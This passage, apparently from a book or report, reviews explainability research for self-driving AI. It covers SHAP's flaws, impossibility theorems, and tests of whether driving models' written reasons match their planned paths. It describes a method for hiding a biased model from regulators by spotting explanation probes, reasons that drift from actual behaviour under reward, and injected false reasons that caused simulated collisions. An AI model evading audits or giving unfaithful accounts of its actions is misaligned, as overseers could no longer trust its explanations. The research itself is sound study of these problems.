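SHAP borrows from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners, according to what each partner adds to every possible group of the others. SHAP treats the inputs as the partners and the model's output as the proceeds. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the formula, which for input i out of n inputs is:

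credit(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average output given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in that average when input i is added. The first bracket weights this change by the chance that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i when inputs arrive one at a time in random order. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each weight is ½.

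The difficult part is v(S), because a network cannot run with an input missing. Other values must replace the absent inputs, and the choice of values affects the result.

In this example, the faulty model brakes at 6 m/s² whenever there are stripes and not at all otherwise, ignoring pedestrians. Of 100 scenes in its data, 40 have both a pedestrian and stripes, 40 have neither, 10 have only a pedestrian and 10 have only stripes. The scene to explain has both, so the car braked at 6 m/s².

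Suppose the engineer fills in absent inputs with values drawn from all 100 scenes. Half of those scenes have stripes, so the average braking with no inputs given is 3. Adding only the pedestrian leaves the average at 3, and adding only the stripes raises it to 6. The pedestrian's credit is ½ × (3 − 3) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 0, and the stripes' credit is ½ × (6 − 3) + ½ × (6 − 3) = 3.

The engineer could instead draw only from scenes that match the inputs already given. Of the 50 scenes with a pedestrian, 40 have stripes, so adding the pedestrian now raises the average braking to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The pedestrian's credit becomes ½ × (4.8 − 3) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 0.9, and the stripes' credit falls to ½ × (6 − 3) + ½ × (6 − 4.8) = 2.1. Another common method fills in the missing inputs from a single reference scene, which gives different numbers again.

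| What stands in for absent inputs | Credit to the pedestrian | Credit to the stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Values from all 100 scenes | 0 | 3 |
| Values from scenes that match the given inputs | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| A reference scene: empty road, no stripes | 0 | 6 |
| A reference scene: empty crosswalk | 0 | 0 |

The model and the scene are the same in every row. Matching on the given inputs gives 30% of the credit to a pedestrian the model ignores, because pedestrians and stripes tend to appear together. Drawing from all the scenes avoids this error, but it can produce combinations that never occur on a road, and a network's output on those may be arbitrary. With an empty crosswalk as the reference, even the stripes get no credit, because the reference scene has them too. A ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless the filling-in rule is reported with it.

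Létoffé and colleagues show that the credit can mislead even when the inputs are unrelated. One of their models has two on/off inputs. It outputs 1 whenever input 1 is on. When input 1 is off, it outputs 1.5 if input 2 is on and −0.5 if input 2 is off. When both are on, input 1 alone guarantees the output, yet SHAP gives it a credit of 0 and gives input 2 a credit of 0.25. Learning that input 1 is on raises the average output by 0.25 if input 2 is unknown, but lowers it by 0.25 if input 2 is already known to be on. SHAP averages these two effects, so they cancel.

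Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores with a different v(S), based on whether fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output. SHAP measures how far each input moves the output from its average, which is a different and legitimate quantity, but few people who read "importance: 0" in a report would take it that way.

### Tests of heat maps and rankings

Attribution methods always produce a result, and it usually looks sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore devised two tests for these methods. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, erasing what it had learned. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. In both tests, a heat map should change a great deal if it depends on what the network has learned.

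Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They would have looked convincing to anyone judging by eye, but they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in any picture without using a trained network.

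Other researchers then criticised the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on some redesigned tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of pure noise scores extremely well. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients. This result deserves weight because covering part of an image is an intervention test. Binder and colleagues advise against using randomisation as the only criterion, which seems right because a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

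A company might also want the explanation to mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to hide a model's bias from a regulator who can only submit cases and read the outputs. SHAP and LIME (a similar method that fits a simple linear model around one case) both submit altered cases to the model. These often look unlike real cases, so a company can train a second model to spot them, then send real cases to the biased model and altered ones to a harmless model. This produced innocuous explanations of models that discriminated by race or gender in tests using data on criminal defendants, local crime and loan applicants.

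*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. A regulator of driving systems could also make the attack much harder by testing with unaltered recordings of real scenes, which the company's software could not easily distinguish from ordinary driving.

Even a well-meaning company has to choose among methods that contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to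 resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement is more comfortable for the data scientist, but it does not establish that the explanations are faithful, because methods with the same weakness can give the same wrong answer.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better engineering cannot remove all of these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the scene being explained and its average output over the reference scenes. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP meets both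 conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

Suppose a network's braking depends only on the distance to a pedestrian. It brakes at 4 m/s² when she is 20 metres away and at an average of 1 m/s² over the reference scenes. Because distance is the only input, completeness requires its credit to be 4 − 1 = 3 m/s². Two networks could both match these figures even if one brakes harder as the pedestrian gets closer and the other, dangerously, brakes more gently. Distance would get a credit of 3 in both, so an engineer who has only that number cannot tell which network is in the car.

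The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. If an engineer uses only the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours near a given scene, the true negative rate is, in the worst case, at most 1 minus the true positive rate, which is no better than guessing. The proof requires some reference data from outside the neighbourhood of the scene, and a class of models flexible enough to take almost any shape outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The result doesn't cover linear models, and attribution works well on them.

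A worst-case theorem does not show how often attribution fails in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. That is discouraging for driving, although the image experiments concerned single pixels, and an explanation of why a car braked does not need to be that fine-grained.

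Their remedy is to change the input and rerun the model repeatedly. In one example, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to find out, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a small change to ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models that started from different random weights may rely on either one, so a ranking that stays the same for all of these models must misdescribe some of them. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. If a lender retrained its model on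 the same data, income could replace debt-to-income ratio at the top of the ranking, which would change the reason the lender gives a rejected applicant.

They recommend averaging each input's SHAP credit over at least 25 separately trained models, ranking the inputs by these averages, and reporting ties where the models disagree. This cuts the rate of reversals to below 1%. The method suits a lender that wants to know what its data support. It would be less useful to a crash investigator, because the average combines the network that was driving with at least 24 others.

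### Features inside the planner

Some researchers now look for readable features inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small planner that takes one front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and chooses among 50 trajectories. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the planner's internal activity. It represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The aim is for each feature to correspond to something a person can recognise.

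The features formed four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. Gagvani and colleagues could recover the route instruction from these groups with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives that instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

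Their edits to the images are more informative. They changed green lights to red, added stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features responded. In one scene, changing the light to red switched the model's plan from driving on to stopping. They then amplified the responsive features one at a time and measured the effect on braking. If a feature passes information about the red light to the braking output, its response to the edit and its effect on braking should have the same sign. The signs matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two quantities was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

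Many features that respond to a red light therefore seem to have little influence on braking. Gagvani and colleagues also compared planned paths only with recordings. The planner never drove, so it is unknown what these interventions would do when the car's movements change what the camera sees.

Finding information in a network does not establish that the network uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a similar gap in vision-language-action models for robots. The researchers could read scene information from inside the network with over 99% success, but traced the problem to the later part that produces the actions.

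Measuring the influence of whole objects gives results that are easier to interpret. *CADET* (2026), from the carmaker Geely's research institute, measures how much each nearby road user influences the path planned by SparseDrive, an existing end-to-end planner. On average, road users who could physically matter had 9.5 times as much influence as those who could not. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user shifted the plan as much as a genuine cause did. A good average can therefore hide planning errors in the few frames that lead to a crash.

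*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) likewise reports that learned correlations with no causal basis frequently affect the predictions of end-to-end models, and offers a way to adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it. *CausalVAD* (2026) questions the value of adding an unreliable explanation to a network that has learned the wrong correlations, and changes the training instead. One shortcut it discusses is a planner's reliance on the car's own past motion, which produces excellent scores on recorded driving. A heat map over the camera image can't reveal this shortcut, because the car's past motion isn't in the image.

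### Evidence that the safety standards call for

Carmakers also need explanations for the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Industry standards describe the evidence it should contain. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that cannot cope with glare. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) points out that ISO 26262 was not written for systems that learn from data, and that ISO 21448 does not define acceptance criteria for AI functions. ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, was still a draft then and came out later in 2024.

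Four NVIDIA employees, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined which explanation methods could supply the evidence that these three documents and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning safety, call for. ISO/PAS 8800, for instance, describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness, which produces an error that can spread through the system. SHAP, the most frequent method in the 84 papers that Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed, returns a ranked list of features. Even an accurate ranking cannot represent such a chain, because it doesn't show which event leads to which.

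Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from clauses like this one and divided them among seven stages of a system's life. They scored six types of explanation on each criterion, considering only whether that type of output could satisfy it in principle.

| Method | What it produces | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram of arrows between variables, with effect sizes | 16 | 3 | 0 |
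| Causal tracing | Path from an effect back to its source | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change that would alter the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | Text about the decision | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at a given stage, they awarded 2 points for satisfying a criterion and 1 for partly satisfying it. They then subtracted the best non-causal score from the best causal score and divided the difference by the maximum possible score. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain of cause and effect, the size of the effect, control for confounding factors, and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model scored 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scored 3, so the gap is (8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 62.5%.

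Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. Besides hazard identification, this applies to incident investigation and data management, which both have a gap of 50%. In incident investigation, an explanation has to separate a root cause from its symptoms, and in data management, it has to find what the dataset is missing. Causal methods had no lead at the other four stages: safety requirements, model development, verification and monitoring on the road.

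### The test on 1,996 driving clips

Under this scoring, a causal diagram gets full marks for having arrows, even if the arrows are wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also checked what three of the methods produce in practice, using an NVIDIA vision-language-action model and 1,996 clips of real driving. They altered the camera images in seven ways (brightness, darkness, noise, fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors), at several strengths, and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. A companion study, *Lost in Fog* by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), gives details of some of these alterations. For instance, multiplying image brightness by 1.6 imitates sun glare, and multiplying it by 0.4 imitates a tunnel entrance.

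The researchers then used software to search the resulting 79,840 records for a causal graph. In all ten repetitions, brightness, darkness and noise were the only disturbances the graph linked to the trajectory. Fog appeared when the researchers relaxed the statistical threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, but rain, blur and blocked sensors were still missing at 0.10. Yet a simple comparison of altered clips with clean ones showed that all seven disturbances moved the trajectory. The statistical test missed rain, blur and blocked sensors because their effects were smaller and at least 92% of the entries in their columns were zeros.

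The simple comparison is a clean intervention test, because Priyadershi and colleagues added fog to the images and changed nothing else. They describe it as correlational evidence that did better than the causal graph, which understates its strength. The causal graph failed at a harder and less necessary task, inferring from a table of records what the researchers had done.

The results for diagnosis were even worse. Crash investigators have to work out the cause from its effects, so the researchers tried to identify each disturbance from its effects further down the system. They were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have scored by always naming the most common disturbance. They consider causal methods necessary at three stages, including incident investigation, but at least in this test, such methods cannot yet identify causes reliably enough for that stage.

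SHAP did moderately well. Priyadershi and colleagues found that when the path changed but the reasoning trace did not, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among the top five factors in 52.9% of cases. In one such case, a slow approach to a stop signal under added brightness, it ranked the brightness eighth. But they applied SHAP to a separate model that predicts how far the path will move, and this model accounted for only about 12% of the variation. The poor ranking may therefore reflect a weak predictor as much as a weakness in SHAP. Grad-CAM does not work with this driving model's design, so they scored it by argument alone, as they did counterfactual explanations and causal tracing.

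### Whether "causal" in a standard means what Pearl means

The verdict on the three stages also depends on how one reads the standards. Where the standards call for causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take this to mean evidence about interventions or counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They acknowledge that this is their choice and that other readings would be more neutral between methods.

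There is a good case for their reading. ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. Also, engineers do a hazard analysis to find out what to change, and removing something that merely accompanies a fault leaves the fault in place.

But listing a technique does not make it compulsory, and safety engineers were drawing up chains of cause and effect from design documents and records of past failures long before Pearl's work. The NTSB's investigators assembled such a chain for the Tempe crash from logs and design rules, without fitting a causal model. As Priyadershi and colleagues describe the clauses, the safety analysis as a whole has to identify the errors and weaknesses. It can draw on several kinds of evidence, so no single explanation method has to produce the entire chain.

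Their published scores allow a rough check on how much the reading matters. They identify five of the 19 criteria as their own formalisations of what the clauses imply. Without those five, the gap would still be at least 50% for data management and 33% for incident investigation, but for hazard identification it would be at least 25%, which might not reach the 30% threshold. So the result seems to depend less on Pearl's definition than on the assumption that one method's output must contain all the evidence.

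They are also a little harsh in treating SHAP as purely associational. When SHAP fills in absent inputs from all scenes, as in the first row of the braking table, it measures how the model responds to inputs that someone has set deliberately. This intervenes on the model but not on the road, and it still produces a list without causal arrows. Finally, the same four people wrote the criteria and did the scoring. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring, and have promised to downgrade any verdict those raters contest.

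These objections still allow a more modest conclusion. At those three stages, a heat map or ranking cannot be the main evidence, and someone has to change something and measure the result. A fitted causal graph could help with this, but judging by the 1,996 clips, a simple before-and-after comparison may work better.

### Using attribution to decide what to test

Engineers need a hypothesis before they can run an intervention test, and attribution methods can suggest hypotheses quickly. Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 hard stops. Engineers cannot try every possible edit on every scene, but they can produce 1,000 heat maps overnight and sort them by the part of the scene they highlight. If 60 of the maps highlight crosswalk stripes with nobody near them, an engineer can erase the stripes from those 60 scenes and run the model again. If the hard braking disappears in 50 of them, she has found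 a shortcut and knows that the training data need more scenes of empty crosswalks and of people crossing elsewhere. If it disappears in only three, the heat maps were misleading, but the test took only an afternoon.

Priyadershi and colleagues similarly see rankings as a way to find candidate triggers and decide what to investigate first. SHAP picks out the right disturbance only about half the time, but that matters little for this purpose because a test will rule out the wrong candidates.

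Attribution is much less useful for showing that a model doesn't rely on the wrong feature. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an attribution method can give an input zero credit even though the output is sensitive to it. A developer could show a regulator many heat maps with no heat on the crosswalk stripes, and the car might still be braking for the stripes. To rule that out, the developer has to erase the stripes and show that the car still stops for the person.

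## Driving models that write out their reasons

When a driving model writes out its reasons, engineers get a hypothesis about why it made each decision. They can test that hypothesis by editing the images, as they would with a heat map, or by changing the written reasons and measuring whether the planned path changes. Several research groups ran this test in 2026, mostly on the Alpamayo models, whose weights the chipmaker NVIDIA has released publicly.

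### From camera images to a reason and a path

NVIDIA introduced the family in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in two seconds of video from two front-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes a short reason, for instance that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans a trajectory for about the next six seconds. A separate decoder produces this trajectory as 64 pairs of numbers, ten per second, each giving an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends).

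The model writes its reason before the decoder plans the trajectory, so the reason can influence the trajectory. But the decoder also uses the model's internal representation of the images, so it can plan a path from the images alone. Most of the later research tries to measure how much the trajectory depends on the text and how much on the images.

Writing the reason takes most of the computing time. On one of NVIDIA's workstation chips, the model takes 99 milliseconds per plan: about 20 to process the images, 70 to write a reason of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), and 9 to produce the trajectory. Without the reason, it would take 29. NVIDIA's target is 100 milliseconds, which allows ten plans a second. Each token takes 1.75 milliseconds, so a second sentence would exceed that target. At 44 mph, the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car travels about 1.4 metres while the model writes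 the reason.

### Where the reasons come from

NVIDIA trained the model to write reasons using 700,000 labelled video segments. Older datasets contained a lot of vague advice to be cautious, and some of their reasons referred to events later in the clip that the driver could not yet have seen. NVIDIA's labelling procedure guards against both problems.

1. The labeller finds the moment of decision, usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
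2. Using only the two seconds before that moment, the labeller lists whatever might have mattered, such as a red light or a cyclist.
3. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15, which includes "yield" and "lane change".
4. Finally, the labeller writes a reason that connects the decision to items on the list from step 2 and to nothing else.

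People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. This procedure produces much tidier reasons, but the labellers did not know why the recorded driver braked. They inferred a reason from the video, as a well-informed bystander would, so a model that imitates them learns to write what such a bystander would say. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model trained this way can plan something different from what it writes.

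It therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for the same scene and training favours the ones that earn a higher reward. For the first of three rewards, another large AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled one. For the second, simple rules converted the trajectory into basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gave 1 point if these matched the behaviour described in the text and 0 otherwise. The third scored the trajectory itself, with penalties for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. NVIDIA reports results for a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters.

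| Training | Grade for the reason | Reason matches path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for the reason and the match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its written reasons, the grade for those reasons rose by almost half, but they matched the model's path less often than before. Someone who read the reasons without checking the path would have thought the explanations had improved.

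Rewarding the match between text and path fixed this, at least by NVIDIA's own measure. But a model can earn that reward either by changing its path to follow its text or by changing its text to describe the path it would have taken anyway, and the score of 0.85 doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Better planning is not the same as a true reason

The reasons seem to help the model drive. On difficult scenes, NVIDIA found that a model trained with reasons had 12% less path error than one trained on trajectories alone (0.868 metres against 0.994, counting the best of six predicted paths). On ordinary scenes the gain was just under 5%. In 75 hard simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three points, so this is weak evidence of improvement. In an NVIDIA road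 test, the model also drove a car through city streets without a human taking over.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. NVIDIA's gains are evidence that the reasons are functional. Learning to write reasons could have produced those gains by training the network to detect the right things, even if the reasons it writes while driving don't affect where the car goes.

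Some developers already treat written reasons as a training aid. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, describes models that learn from written reasons and then produce little or no text while driving. A car built this way would save most of those 70 milliseconds and might well drive just as safely, but a crash investigator would have no written reasons to read.

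### Changing the reason while the scene stays the same

To find out whether a reason affects the path, researchers have to change the reason. At KAIST, a South Korean research university, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). Their test has five steps.

1. Run the model on a scene and save its reason and its path.
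2. Rewrite the reason so that it means something else. For example, nudging left around a truck on the right becomes nudging right around a truck on the left.
3. Put the new reason in place of the old one, keep the images and everything else as they were, and let the model plan again.
4. Measure how far the path moved, as the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths.
5. Do the same with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning, and subtract the result.

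effect of meaning = (movement after the changed reason) − (movement after the paraphrase)

The effect of a paraphrase must be subtracted because a network can react to any change in wording, even one that keeps the meaning. If reversing a reason moves the path by 0.80 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.16 metres (invented figures), only 0.64 metres can be due to the change in meaning.

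Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, on recordings of real driving. Reversing the model's stated decision moved the path an average of 0.639 metres further than paraphrasing the decision did. Blanking out the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres. Reversing the decision therefore had about a fifth of the effect of blanking out the cameras (0.639 ÷ 3.28 = 0.195), and no other change of meaning in any of the four models had a larger relative effect.

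Whether a fifth is a lot depends on the edit. If the new reason calls for a nudge to the other side of the lane, a car that followed it completely would move perhaps a metre or two sideways, so 0.64 metres would be a respectable response. But if the reason changes from stopping to carrying on at 10 m/s, the path should change much more. Braking at 2 m/s², the car would stop after 25 metres, while at a steady speed it would cover 64 metres in the plan's 6.4 seconds. The end of the path should then move by nearly 40 metres, but the average movement there was 2.1 metres. Separate results for nudges and stops would be more informative than the comparison with blank cameras.

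The other models responded quite differently. AutoVLA writes a structured chain of reasoning and then its path in the same output stream. ORION answers several questions about the scene and then plans from a compressed internal summary. The table gives the movement in metres, after subtracting the movement caused by the paraphrase in every column but the last.

| Model | Reason deleted | Filler instead of a reason | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
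|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

The filler, a string of full stops as long as the original text, shifted the paths of AutoVLA and ORION further than an instruction to do the opposite did. Both models apparently need some text in that position but are hardly affected by its meaning. AutoVLA's results were similar on a second set of recordings.

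Changing Alpamayo 1.5's written decision moved the path, but deleting the reason altogether had almost no effect. This is possibly because the model usually gets what it needs from the images, so a correct reason adds little, while a wrong one can still pull the car off course. If so, it would be hard to learn from the text why the car behaved well.

Manalu and colleagues also removed from the images the object that the model had named in its reason, 157 times for Alpamayo 1.5, and ran the model again. The new reasons consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras record. The trajectory did not always change with the reason. In one scene the reason changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

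### Agreement without influence

Agreement between a model's written reason and its path does not show that the reason influenced the path. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's unedited reason mentioned going left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path agreed with its text in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5's agreed in only 71 of 155, slightly fewer than a coin toss would give. Yet AutoVLA's path depended less on the meaning of its text than Alpamayo 1.5's did.

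Working at Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in *VLADriveBench*, where they tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA. To check their method, they first fed each model its own reason back. This changed nothing in the Alpamayo models and moved ORION's path by less than two millimetres.

They then took a text that ORION had written when it braked, and inserted it at every step of a drive down an empty street. Although the text recommended keeping up speed, it shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling its words into nonsense shortened the path almost as much, by 0.429 metres. Replacing it with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened the path by 0.846 metres. ORION used that word in all its descriptions of the route, and seems to have learned some association with it that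 is unrelated to any reason for braking.

A text saying that a pedestrian was blocking the lane, with an instruction to slow down and stop, raised ORION's average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s.

Yet ORION had looked more faithful when Nguyen and colleagues just compared each model's text with its driving. ORION's stated intention about speed matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement dropped to 13% at middle distance from a stopped car in its lane. Part of the reason is that the Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling while their text still called for slowing down. ORION scored high because its text and path responded separately to the same scene. A regulator who had only recordings of the two models could easily have preferred ORION by mistake.

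Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning. The instruction to stop for a stationary car shortened its two-second path by 0.391 metres, and the instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the false reason about a stationary car throughout a drive, the changes added up. After 5.9 seconds, the car Alpamayo was driving had travelled 20.1 metres less than it would have without the false reason.

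This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly told Alpamayo 1.5 that the way was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. When the model wrote its own reasons, it stopped every time. Four runs per scene in an unfamiliar simulator are weak evidence of how often this might happen on a road, but they show that a reason that influences the car can also mislead it.

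### Questions about cause

Asking a model questions can also test its understanding of cause and effect. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes. A typical scene has a moving car, a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and a parked car. The moving car is going because the light is green, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. A model has to tell these apart and work out what would change if, say, the light turned red.

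The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the causal questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. It was a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically to drive. Alpamayo 1.5, which Chembu and colleagues identify as built from that model, got only 36.9%. They counted unreadable answers as wrong, so Alpamayo may have lost some points because of its answer format, but their comparisons suggest that training for driving can damage a model's ability to answer causal questions.

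Models that answered well did not plan noticeably better. The correlation between answer quality and path error was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative.

The most direct evidence in *CausalDriveBench* about written reasons comes from a much smaller experiment with four models and one scene. When Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with texts that called for incompatible behaviour, Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change. OpenREAD, another driving model, also kept the same path as long as it had the images. With only one scene, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

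### Why the same model looks faithful in one study and not in another

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons strong and Manalu and colleagues call it weak, but their measurements differ less than these descriptions suggest. In both studies, changing the meaning of a single reason moved the planned path by well under a metre on average. Nguyen and colleagues judged that shift against how much it varied, so a small but regular effect counts as large. Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of blanking the cameras, which makes almost any shift look small. The 20 metres came from repeating the false reason for almost six seconds, and a test on recorded footage can't reproduce that because the car never moves.

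NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real video, so CARLA's computer-generated streets probably weaken their vision and increase the text's influence on the path. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the effects they measured as upper bounds. ORION's makers trained it on CARLA data, so this caveat does not apply to it, and both groups found that the text's meaning has little effect on its path.

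The name "Alpamayo-R1" refers to more than one set of weights. Manalu and colleagues say the version NVIDIA released learned only by imitation, without the rewards that raised the match from 0.62 to 0.85. That version's weak results therefore don't contradict NVIDIA's figures, which describe a different and much smaller model. Alpamayo 1.5 did go through reinforcement learning, and it responded more to meaning than R1 did in both studies. The rewards may well have helped, although Nguyen and colleagues note that the newer model also had more data and a stronger starting point.

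The count of 71 matches in 155 scenes is probably too low. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, but a nudge is usually less than a couple of metres, and a bend in the road can carry the car much further the other way. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) give an example in *Drive the Thoughts*. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its starting direction because the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as stated.

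Nobody has recounted the 155 scenes in this way, so it is unclear how many of the 84 mismatches would disappear. Yu and colleagues' own count found a lower rate of mismatches. They had people judge 100 reasons that were accurate and sensible, and in 26 of them the path did not match the stated manoeuvre. Curved roads cannot explain those 26, because the judges could see the road.

### Training a model to mean what it writes

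Foutter and colleagues tried to train for faithfulness directly. They first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. Its paths often improved while its reasons stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding better paths evidently does not improve the reasons.

The researchers' own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, then outputs a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links between these steps, such as whether the description fits the images and whether the path carries out the justification. The planner earned a reward for each link that held. If the text described a cyclist ahead, justified slowing down and gave a decision to yield, but the path sped up, the last two links, which involve the path, would fail.

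On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of cases. They held in 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths, and in 57.5% for one rewarded for reasons that resembled an expert's, which is similar to NVIDIA's approach. The planner that reached 61.4% had a path error only about 4% higher than the one rewarded for accuracy alone.

The gain over NVIDIA's kind of reward is modest, and the measurement is somewhat circular because Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and scored the results. In a sample, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of links, so its judgments are reasonable, but the planner may have partly learned Gemini's biases.

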